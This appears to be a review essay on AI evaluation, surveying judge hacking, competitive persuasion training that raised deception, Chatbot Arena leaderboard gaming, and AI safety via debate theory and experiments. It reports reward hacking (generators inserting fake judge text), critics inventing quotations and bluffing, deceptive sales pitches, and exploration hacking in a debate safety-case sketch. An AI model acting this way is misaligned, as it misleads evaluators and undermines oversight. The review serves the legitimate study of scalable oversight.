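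Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from unit tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

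One task was to merge number ranges that touch or overlap. The winning program also merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge found the line that caused this, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. In two runs, the judge gave scores of at least 0.8 to 90 and 93 of the 96 programs even though they failed the hidden tests. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no program that failed the hidden tests scored that high.

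On a second task, reading durations from text, the judge's solution was wrong. When the judge committed to it first, the number of such programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run the programs ended up passing exactly as many hidden tests as the judge's solution, so the search had reproduced the judge's mistake.

A smaller and cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs on the range task. It had solved that task in three out of three attempts, and Opus in one out of three. General capability was therefore a poor guide to which judge would hold up. Gozel tested only four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. (Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.)

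Few developers seem to use the remedy. Gozel examined 24 relevant default judge configurations in popular evaluation software. None of them had the remedy, and nine used the version that barely worked for Zhou.

### People who aren't sure

Human judges have the same weakness. As Zhou notes, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that both people and the models trained on their preferences can prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

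*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which language models argued for either a right or a wrong answer. Among people who started with the right answer, those who were more confident were harder to mislead. People with little confidence were about as easy to move toward a wrong answer as toward a right one. People grading superhuman outputs will usually have little confidence, because the work is beyond their understanding.

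Language models judging an argument do somewhat better, but they are also swayed by its length. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave in more often to rebuttals that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. However, they gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Unlike the training described so far in this section, the training in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) involved a contest. It used two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

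For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each compared the two and voted for one. The simplest form of training had the model imitate the message that won the majority. In a second form, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the 20 voters thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as claims the source material didn't support.

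The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training, and the last two columns give the share of messages with misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Win rate | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
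| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts also increased for both models. In one pitch, a model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. The voters saw only the two pitches, so an invented material could persuade them as well as a real one.

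The effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different forms of training. With 1,024 products in the test set, Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged over three runs of the detector, not over repeated training, so it's hard to say how many of the smaller increases would recur if the models were trained again. The rise in disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to dismiss as chance.

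Deception and winning didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more deceptive but won hardly any more often, while Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive. The evidence suggests that a contest before an audience that can't check the facts doesn't penalize false claims, and that training on such a contest often produces more false claims.

The gains carried over to people in the one case where El and Zou tested this. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

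### Gaming a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a contest with human judges and a lot of money at stake. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of its votes and found two ways for companies to climb the rankings without building a generally better model. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The first was to enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Ratings contain random error, so the best of several results will usually be too high even if the versions are equally good. For example, if the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two identical models will on average be rated about 6 points above its true rating, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

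Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The second way was to train on data from the site. Companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and more than 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They tested each version on 500 prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

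| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. They are probably partly right, but MMLU is a weak test of this claim because practice on visitors' questions could make a model better at answering them without teaching it new facts. Some of the gain may have been an improvement people would want.

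Both methods differ somewhat from fooling a judge, and both also work on absolute scores. Publishing the luckiest result works on any score with random error, and training on the site's prompts resembles studying past exam papers. Both methods break the link between a higher rating and a better model, which is what premise 4 requires, but they don't show that relative evaluation is easier to game than absolute evaluation.

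### Judges that prefer their own work

Models can also be poor judges of their own work, which matters when they judge contests that include their answers. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's work, grading the results as it would an employee's. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six leading models met that standard.

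*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own work. It ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under study too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Researchers have also found that AI judges tend to favor answers they wrote themselves, a bias called self-preference. In a discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, one commenter suggests this happens because a model evaluates an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, right or wrong, so each finds the other's answer convincing.

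If that is the cause, it also weakens Zhou's remedy. A judge that commits to its own answer first will still accept a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake, and copies of one model make the same mistakes more often than unrelated models do. In a tournament among one model's answers, like the one in *ArenaRL*, self-preference gives no answer an advantage for coming from that model. But it would distort a contest against a person's work or a different model's, and developers would need such contests to tell whether a model has surpassed people or other models.

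### Whether contests are to blame

The claim that competition itself makes models deceptive is easy to confuse with the claim that a model will exploit any fixed judge if it trains against that judge for long enough, with or without an opponent.

The evidence for the second claim is much better. Zhou and Gozel both found severe judge hacking with judges that scored each answer separately. It also happened when the model wasn't judging itself. Training Qwen against a separate Llama judge still left a 40-point gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy. But "any judge" is too strong, because some Gemma runs avoided judge hacking, and judges that could solve the task and had to commit to an answer resisted it well. A fairer version is that a model will tend to find a judge's errors when they are within reach and it can't earn the reward more easily by being right.

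The main experiments in *Moloch's Bargain*, which looks like the natural evidence for the first claim, have no absolute-scoring control. El and Zou always trained on votes between two messages. They would have needed to train a second group of models on the same simulated customers' ratings of one pitch at a time. A customer rating how likely they are to buy a watch case might be just as impressed by a false claim that it contains silicone.

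The experiment by Tripathi and colleagues with rewritten answers is still the best hint that comparison makes matters worse, but it tested judges and involved no training. Combining it with Zhou's hidden check would settle much of the question. The combined study would train one model on single verdicts and another on pairwise verdicts, with the same judge and problems, and measure which model produces more wrong answers that pass.

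Even if the two came out equal, premise 4 would be doubtful wherever a judge picks the winner, because competition was supposed to keep working after single scores had failed. But in these contests, the opponent only supplied a second message. A rival seller who had read the product description could have told the customers that it didn't mention silicone.

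## Why debate sets two models against each other

AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal, has the opponent show the judge what is wrong with the other side's case, as the rival seller could have done.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei explain the idea with Go in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A novice can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show its best reply, and the two copies can play on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the points. If the recommended move was a mistake, the second copy could have exploited it. Self-play in Go is therefore already a debate, with the winner decided by the rules of the game instead of a human judge.

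Researchers hope that a debate about a contract or a research plan can end at a point simple enough for a person to decide. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker supervisors give correct feedback to stronger systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea behind these methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

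### The rules of a debate

In its simplest form, a debate has five rules.

1. Both models see the same question.
2. Each model states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each model tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

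Both debaters can be copies of one network, as in other forms of self-play. After training, users need only the answer from step 2, not the debate. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect that a reward model imitating the human judges will decide most training debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. The first model says Alaska and the second says Bali, which the judge prefers. The first model objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather, because each model uses its turn for the point that matters most. A debate can therefore be short even when a full list of arguments would be enormous. If both models play well, the line of argument they choose is evidence about the ones they left out.

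Debate depends on each model sticking to its first answer. If one model recommends Alaska for a vacation, the other counters with Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of holding a player to its answer in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and two players took turns choosing which six. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar didn't have to. With six random pixels and no debate, the classifier recognized 59.4% of the digits.

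In the full proposal, nobody assigns a model to the wrong side, so both are free to tell the truth. Whether they do so depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the researchers hope that a Nash equilibrium of the game has both models telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They don't treat the claim as a general law, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

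### Reducing a dispute to one addition

The claim is easiest to believe for arithmetic. Suppose a judge has time to add two numbers but not eight. The eight numbers are 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6, 1 and 8, which add up to 40. Alice, the first debater, says the total is 45, and Bob, the second, disputes it. Alice must then give a total for each half of the list, and Bob chooses which half to dispute next.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | True total | Alice's totals for the halves | Bob's choice |
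|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6, 1, 8 | 45 | 40 | 21 and 24 | second half |
| 4, 6, 1, 8 | 24 | 19 | 10 and 14 | second half |
| 1, 8 | 14 | 9 | – | – |

The judge adds 1 and 8, gets 9, and Alice loses. At each earlier step, the judge only has to check that Alice's two halves add up to the total she has just defended. Alice can move her error, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had told the truth, both halves would be right at every turn, and Bob would lose whichever he chose.

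The method scales well, since 19 splits reduce a list of 1,048,576 numbers to a single addition. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a huge number, where the judge ends up checking whether a single number is prime.

The contest helped the judge only because Bob led the judge to a sum that the judge could do. If Bob had just answered that the total was 40, the judge would have had two totals and no way to choose between them, like a visitor to Chatbot Arena who can't assess either answer. Rewarding the winner might then have trained both models only to sound confident.

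Finding the false sum takes skill. If Bob had picked halves at random, he would have reached it in one debate out of four, and in one out of about 524,000 for the longer list. Irving and colleagues therefore want debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. So an opponent in a debate has to do more than premise 3 requires. It has to keep up with the model and turn its own objections into something the judge can check.

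### How far a limited judge can reach

Irving and colleagues compare debate with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could carry out. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough definition of what is feasible.

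The problems that such a judge can solve depend on how much help it gets.

| The judge's task | Question it can settle | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Does H accept q? | P | Adding up a list |
| Check a proposed solution | Is there an x such that H accepts q and x? | NP | Finding a timetable without clashes |
| Judge a claim and one reply | Is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts q, x and y? | Σ₂P | Finding a plan that no single objection defeats |
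| Judge a debate of polynomial length | The same, with many more turns | PSPACE | Finding the winner of a board game under perfect play |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. Rewarding a model for answers that a judge approves works for these problems, because the judge only has to check the solution the model finds. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

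Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard result that every such problem can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns making statements, and Alice wins if the judge accepts at the end. The answer to the problem is yes if Alice can win whatever Bob replies at each turn, and no otherwise, so the winner between two perfect players gives the answer. With 100 turns and two options at each turn, there are about 10³⁰ possible debates, but the judge reads only the one that takes place.

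Irving, Christiano and Amodei call this an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. The analogy assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misapplies H.

The PSPACE result also does not show by itself that the judge needs two debaters. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can verify any answer in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted model. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that such proofs need a problem with an exact mathematical definition. The fairness of a contract clause has no such definition, and the only way to find out what people think of it is to ask them. Shamir's theorem no longer holds when a computation depends on such answers, but two competing models can still make efficient verification possible. This is a better argument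 for competition than the PSPACE result because it identifies a case where the standard methods for questioning one model fail.

### When honesty costs too much computation

A truthful debater may need an exhaustive search to defend its answer. The original theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debater's computing power. A real model's computing power is limited, so a liar could win because its opponent can't complete the search needed to defend the truth.

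Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, requires the honest side to win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, one debater, Alice, writes out her reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the earlier ones it depends on. For reasoning with T steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to T · log T, but the number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is.

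People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because she considers it flawed. She states how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say 75%. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

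The guarantee requires that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. If no answer's probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion must be off by at most K · δ. The number of human judgments grows with K². An average over many people's opinions easily meets this requirement, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer flips the result.

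The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI system's own reasoning can be short even when the version that people could check is far too long to produce. The debaters would then have to go back to splitting claims and following one branch, as in the sum.

### Flaws that neither side can find

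Splitting worked for the sum because Bob could add up each half himself and see which was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes cases where he can't do this. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters can know there is a flaw, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Suppose x is the product of two primes with 300 digits each. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One range does, but neither debater knows which. Bob has to guess, and Alice splits the range he picks into four again. After about 500 splits, only one number is left for the judge to check. It is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins even though her claim is false.

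In this case Bob could show the judge the fast test. The danger is in arguments that have no such shortcut. The judge couldn't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob suspects a hidden flaw, because Alice would then also lose when x was prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob can express doubt without finding the flaw. Alice becomes the prover, and Bob becomes the estimator.

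1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The more probability Bob puts on Alice's answer, the likelier she is to get a small reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another. If these don't fit his probability for the whole claim, Alice gains in proportion to the gap when she predicted the right direction, and loses when she predicted the wrong one.
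4. Alice chooses one part, and the debate continues with that part as the claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the result is compared with Bob's probability in the same way.

In the example, Bob gives a 0% chance that x is prime. He says that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely, so each of Alice's four statements has a 75% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, and Alice gains nothing. Whichever statement she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's 75% is off by 25 percentage points. When she splits that range again, he gives each new statement 93.75%, which is off by about 6 points, and the errors keep shrinking with further splits. Alice can't profit from these errors because she doesn't know where the factor is.

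Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob, with not much more computing power, who keeps her average reward low. An honest Alice can beat any Bob, but only if two conditions hold. The first is provability, which means that a single model can correctly answer every part that comes up. The second is stability, which means that if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ · ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small.

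For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug found it effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument with 100 indispensable steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the whole argument. Alice also has this problem when she truthfully claims that a number is prime, because Bob can give the same probabilities as before and she can show only that he was slightly wrong at each step. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments along with the obfuscated ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

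Many mathematical proofs depend on every step, so the researchers suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* questions whether debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that are correlated, as when several studies share the same mistake.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If Alice splits claims into four parts over ten rounds and Bob picks parts at random, he finds a single flaw about once in a million debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so with ρ = 2 it would be on the order of a thousand. But the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts, 4,096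 for four and about a billion for ten.

A larger gap is that the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him with a procedure nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. It is not known whether ordinary training would find him. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, but three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

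### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

The judge of a debate may need to know surprisingly little about its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a lemma on page 1,729 contains the first mistake, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The two debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what the technical words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they leave open whether people can judge such debates reliably.

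Systematic errors are harder to deal with than ignorance. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call supervising modern AI systems a formidable challenge because the systems act quickly, opaquely and at large scale. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits them with the worst-case concern that a judge who does well on average may still fail on the claims an adversary can steer a debate toward.

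A judge that would answer 99% of a million ordinary questions correctly will still be wrong every time if the debaters learn to end every dispute on one of the 10,000 questions it would get wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) calls judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes letting one debater, Bob, overrule the human judge on a small fraction ε of questions. Bob must commit in advance to a rule for choosing these questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, his opponent, Alice, wins only if her argument would survive errors on any such set of questions. An argument that depends on a single doubtful judgment would fail, though one that rests on many separate judgments might survive.

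The proposal depends on what ε is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the questions people normally face, the debaters can still concentrate on the rare ones that people get wrong. If it is a fraction of the questions that come up in debates, nobody knows how often people are wrong about those. A commenter also argues that all the judgments bearing on one question may be a tiny fraction of the total, so a Bob who has seen the question could overrule every one of them and defeat a correct argument. Researchers also can't measure the error rate where they have no true answers to compare with. One person in the discussion suggests raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little, which would base the choice on usefulness instead of safety.

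### Whether competing debaters can learn

These guarantees all apply to debaters who already play well, and training may not produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues saw a risk that training would cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Two models that have become honest may forget how to expose lies, since neither tells any, and then one can start lying again and win for a while.

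*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the learning itself. In its model, the debaters know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge actually uses. In each round, a proposer answers a question, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdicts but never the true answers. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false.

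If responders aim only to minimize their worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, even one that leaves false answers unchallenged, because a perfect proposer wins every round. In a small example, two debaters with this goal have a one-in-four chance of settling permanently on a false answer. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure the debaters by regret, which for the responder means only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of mistakes can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. When measured this way, the debaters in the example make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the debates go on. So far, these results support adversarial debate, provided that it has the right objective.

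In another example, cooperation works better than competition. One special question has an unknown answer, but the judge's verdict always reveals it, whatever the debaters say. The other questions all have known answers, but the proposer can defend them only by guessing which of two arguments will work, so it loses half the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the special question's answer from the first verdict on it. Competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even when their worst-case regret is as low as possible, because the proposer may guess anew each time the special question comes up and still do no worse than it must on the others.

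This example supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's introduction, where the researchers call learning impossible for adversaries in such cases. A proposer that remembered the judge's last verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret, but it would win more rounds and make at most one mistake. Training that rewards wins would favor this proposer, so competing debaters can learn here, although the worst-case goal doesn't require them to.

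Cooperation also assumes that much of the problem is already solved. Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters share the goal of giving correct answers, but debate training is supposed to produce that goal. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models for honesty and decided against it. Developers have no independent measure of honesty, so two models could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. In a zero-sum game, each model gains by exposing the other's lies.

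The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying, and they hold even when the debaters cooperate. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no. If it is yes, only one of 80 possible arguments will get the judge to say so, and if it is no, none will. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so a full search takes 40 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no while they search, they make 20 mistakes. If the judge errs ten times, each time on the one argument that would have revealed the answer, the debaters may have to search eleven times and make 220 mistakes.

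Lechner and colleagues prove that, for any d, there are problems on which debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k · d, whatever strategy is used. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct labels except for k wrong ones, the number of mistakes is about k plus terms that grow more slowly.

These worst cases assume that the judge's errors fall where they do the most damage. Random errors would rarely affect the one verdict that matters, but a debater that can win by exploiting the judge's errors is rewarded for finding them. The worst case is therefore more relevant to debate than to most other kinds of learning.

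### What a safety case would still need

In a safety case, developers give their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center.

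The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments and the human judgments are reliable enough. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition to prevent obfuscated arguments.

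Debate doesn't address one obstacle to the first claim, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. If its opponent is a copy that does the same, neither will lose by staying silent. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to stop training the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters weren't holding back.

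The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where no single wrong answer could be disastrous, and the sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its development, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

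Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument from their sketch yet. Developers could test part of it with trial debates on questions whose answers they already know, to see how often human judges choose the right side. Good results might not carry over to the questions debate is meant for, whose answers nobody can check.

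## What experiments on debate have found

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but for years most experiments tested only whether a judge decides better after reading a debate. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a full training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the debates and rewards. They used the answers only to measure whether the model was getting better at mathematics or just at winning debates.

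### Training a model against its own critic

A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides. It wrote a solution as the generator, then read that solution and wrote a short critique as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the votes set the rewards. With six of the eight votes, for example, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

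The generator and the critic were the same model with different prompts, so training it meant training it both to solve problems and to attack solutions. The judge, whose weights were frozen, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but no critic (ordinary RLAIF) and, separately, with the answer key (RLVR).

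| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6%) and the answer key (77.3%), reaching 74.7%, a gain of only about two percentage points. The comparison rests on four debate runs, three runs with the judge alone and one with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

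### Staying at the peak

The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to add passages to its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

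A developer could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but would need an answer key to find it. Without one, the developer would see only the reward, which was still rising. The 72.6% in the table therefore overstates how well the judge alone would do on a task with no answer key, because the researchers picked the best point in each run by checking the answers. A method that stays near its best level doesn't require anyone to know when to stop.

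Win rates between copies of one model don't show whether it is improving, so the researchers played generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in the training run. The generator seemed to improve for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared, although comparing only versions close together in training could miss a slow cycle.

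The plateau is a problem for premise 3, that comparison with an improving opponent keeps separating better outputs from worse ones. Both players stopped improving, for reasons the researchers don't know, when training with the answer key could still have improved the model.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before attacking it, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long answers, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced enough for accuracy to hold, though the critic was more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. However, even 150 words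 may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Even the short critiques disappointed the researchers. Some pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims, but others contained quibbles about the problem's wording or claims, in capitals, that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge, but training overrode these instructions by rewarding the critic for making the generator lose.

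In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. They can tolerate some lying by the critic because users will see only the generator's first answer, and the critique is only used to produce an accurate reward. But they don't find the critic's tricks reassuring. A limit that stops the tricks may also prevent good objections.

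The researchers also trained critics with the answer key to find out what was limiting their performance. The critics learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on their own verdicts, but improved only slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Debate requires convincing the judge, which a critic may fail to do even when it knows a solution is wrong.

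### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To make the judge depend more on the debaters, the researchers switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the generator. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable without a critic, and the generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with an unrestricted judge and a critic alone. Adding a rebuttal did not help the unrestricted judge.

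Accuracy improved, which is encouraging, but the debates themselves became worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and bluffed about errors, and the generator replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The rebuttal presumably helped because the generator could point out that a quotation was false.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop deceiving as easily.

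### Wrong verdicts that can still teach

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with a solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

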